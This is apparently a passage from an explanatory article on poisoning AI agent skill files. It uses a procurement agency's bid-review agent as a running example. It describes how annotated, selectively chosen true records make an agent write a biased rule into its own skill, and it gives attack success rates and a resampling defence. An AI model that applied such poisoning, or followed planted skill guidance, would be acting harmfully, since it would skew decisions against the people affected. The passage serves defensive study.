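Metere points out that a malicious skill can have build records as good as a harmless one's. The xz attacker, Jia Tan, had become an official maintainer, so a signature from that account on the malicious releases would have been genuine. As with the agency's archive of scores, a signature still gives investigators a name to start from.

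Many public skills lack basic records of this kind. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 58.73% shared a name with at least one other. Few declared a version or listed their dependencies. The team also cites a complaint from users of Anthropic's Claude that skills spread as copies, without a record of their source or version.

A skill can also depend on other skills. Between 60% and 78% of the security-relevant skill dependencies were indirect, so someone who read only the main skill would not see them. The slanted sentence could reach the bid reviewer through an indirect dependency, such as a general skill for evaluating suppliers. Copies also make it harder to confirm that a malicious skill has been fully removed. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill still in another developer's project.

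### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some agents write their own skill files. Software analyses records of tasks the agent completed successfully, works out which methods seemed to help, and writes them down for later use. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful guidance can form in such a file without anyone editing it.

The attacker can choose some of the successful records the agent learns from and attach comments to them, but can't change the records, the results or the finished skill. The attacker picks records from several kinds of task in which a certain habit really helped, and adds comments crediting the habit for the success. The agent then writes the habit down as a general rule and leaves out the conditions that made it work.

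In the agency's case, an official might pick 15 past contracts for mountain roads, all won by local firms that knew the drainage problems and finished on time. Every record is true, and the official's comments credit local experience. The agent concludes that it should prefer the firm with longer experience in the region. This is the same sentence as before, except that no person wrote it. The advice may be poor for city streets, where it also favours the incumbent.

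The researchers tested the attack on two systems that turn experience into skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, using 15 records each time. The table shows the agent's accuracy before and after the attack. The attack success rate counts errors attributable to the planted rule.

| Task | System | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | AutoSkill | 94% → 24% | 73.7% |
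| | Trace2Skill | 92% → 13% | 71.1% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | AutoSkill | 80% → 58% | 17.9% |
| | Trace2Skill | 79% → 4% | 95.7% |
| Writing data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 54% → 44% | 30.6% |
| | Trace2Skill | 54% → 36% | 36.6% |

The abstract gives only the highest success rate, 95.7%, but the attack was much weaker in several other settings. It was also not subtle, since an agency that tested its agent before and after adding the skill would see accuracy fall from 79% to 4%. A rule that affected only borderline cases would be harder to notice, but the researchers did not test one.

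The harm depended on both the comments and the way the records were organised across different kinds of task, not on the true records alone. When the team left out the comments, AutoSkill's accuracy on the first task was 96%, slightly higher than without any attack. It was also 96% when they kept the comments but did not organise the records this way. The influence of presentation and arrangement is easy to overlook when every record is genuine.

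More obvious attacks usually failed. In 36 trials of two earlier methods, which put the unwanted behaviour directly into the records, the systems rejected the behaviour in 24, kept only part of it in nine, and included all of it in the finished skill in three.

This weakens provenance as a defence. The history of the agency's skill file would correctly show that the agent wrote it, that nobody edited it and that every contract behind it finished on time. To be useful, it would also have to include the records the agent did not learn from and show who made the selection and who wrote the comments.

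With a complete log, the agency could compare the selection with the alternatives. If local firms won half of all the contracts that finished on time, the chance that 15 contracts drawn at random would all have gone to local firms is

(1/2)¹⁵ = 1 in 32,768.

The official may have had an innocent reason for choosing them, such as having managed only mountain roads. Either way, the agency could have the agent write the skill again several times, each time from a new random sample of successful contracts and without the comments. If the preference for local firms disappeared, it probably came from the selection or the comments rather than from the agency's experience as a whole.

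Zhang and colleagues conclude that systems that learn skills need to preserve the conditions under which a method works. If the file limited the preference to mountain roads, the agent would be less likely to apply it to city streets, and a reviewer could check the preference against the 15 contracts it came from.
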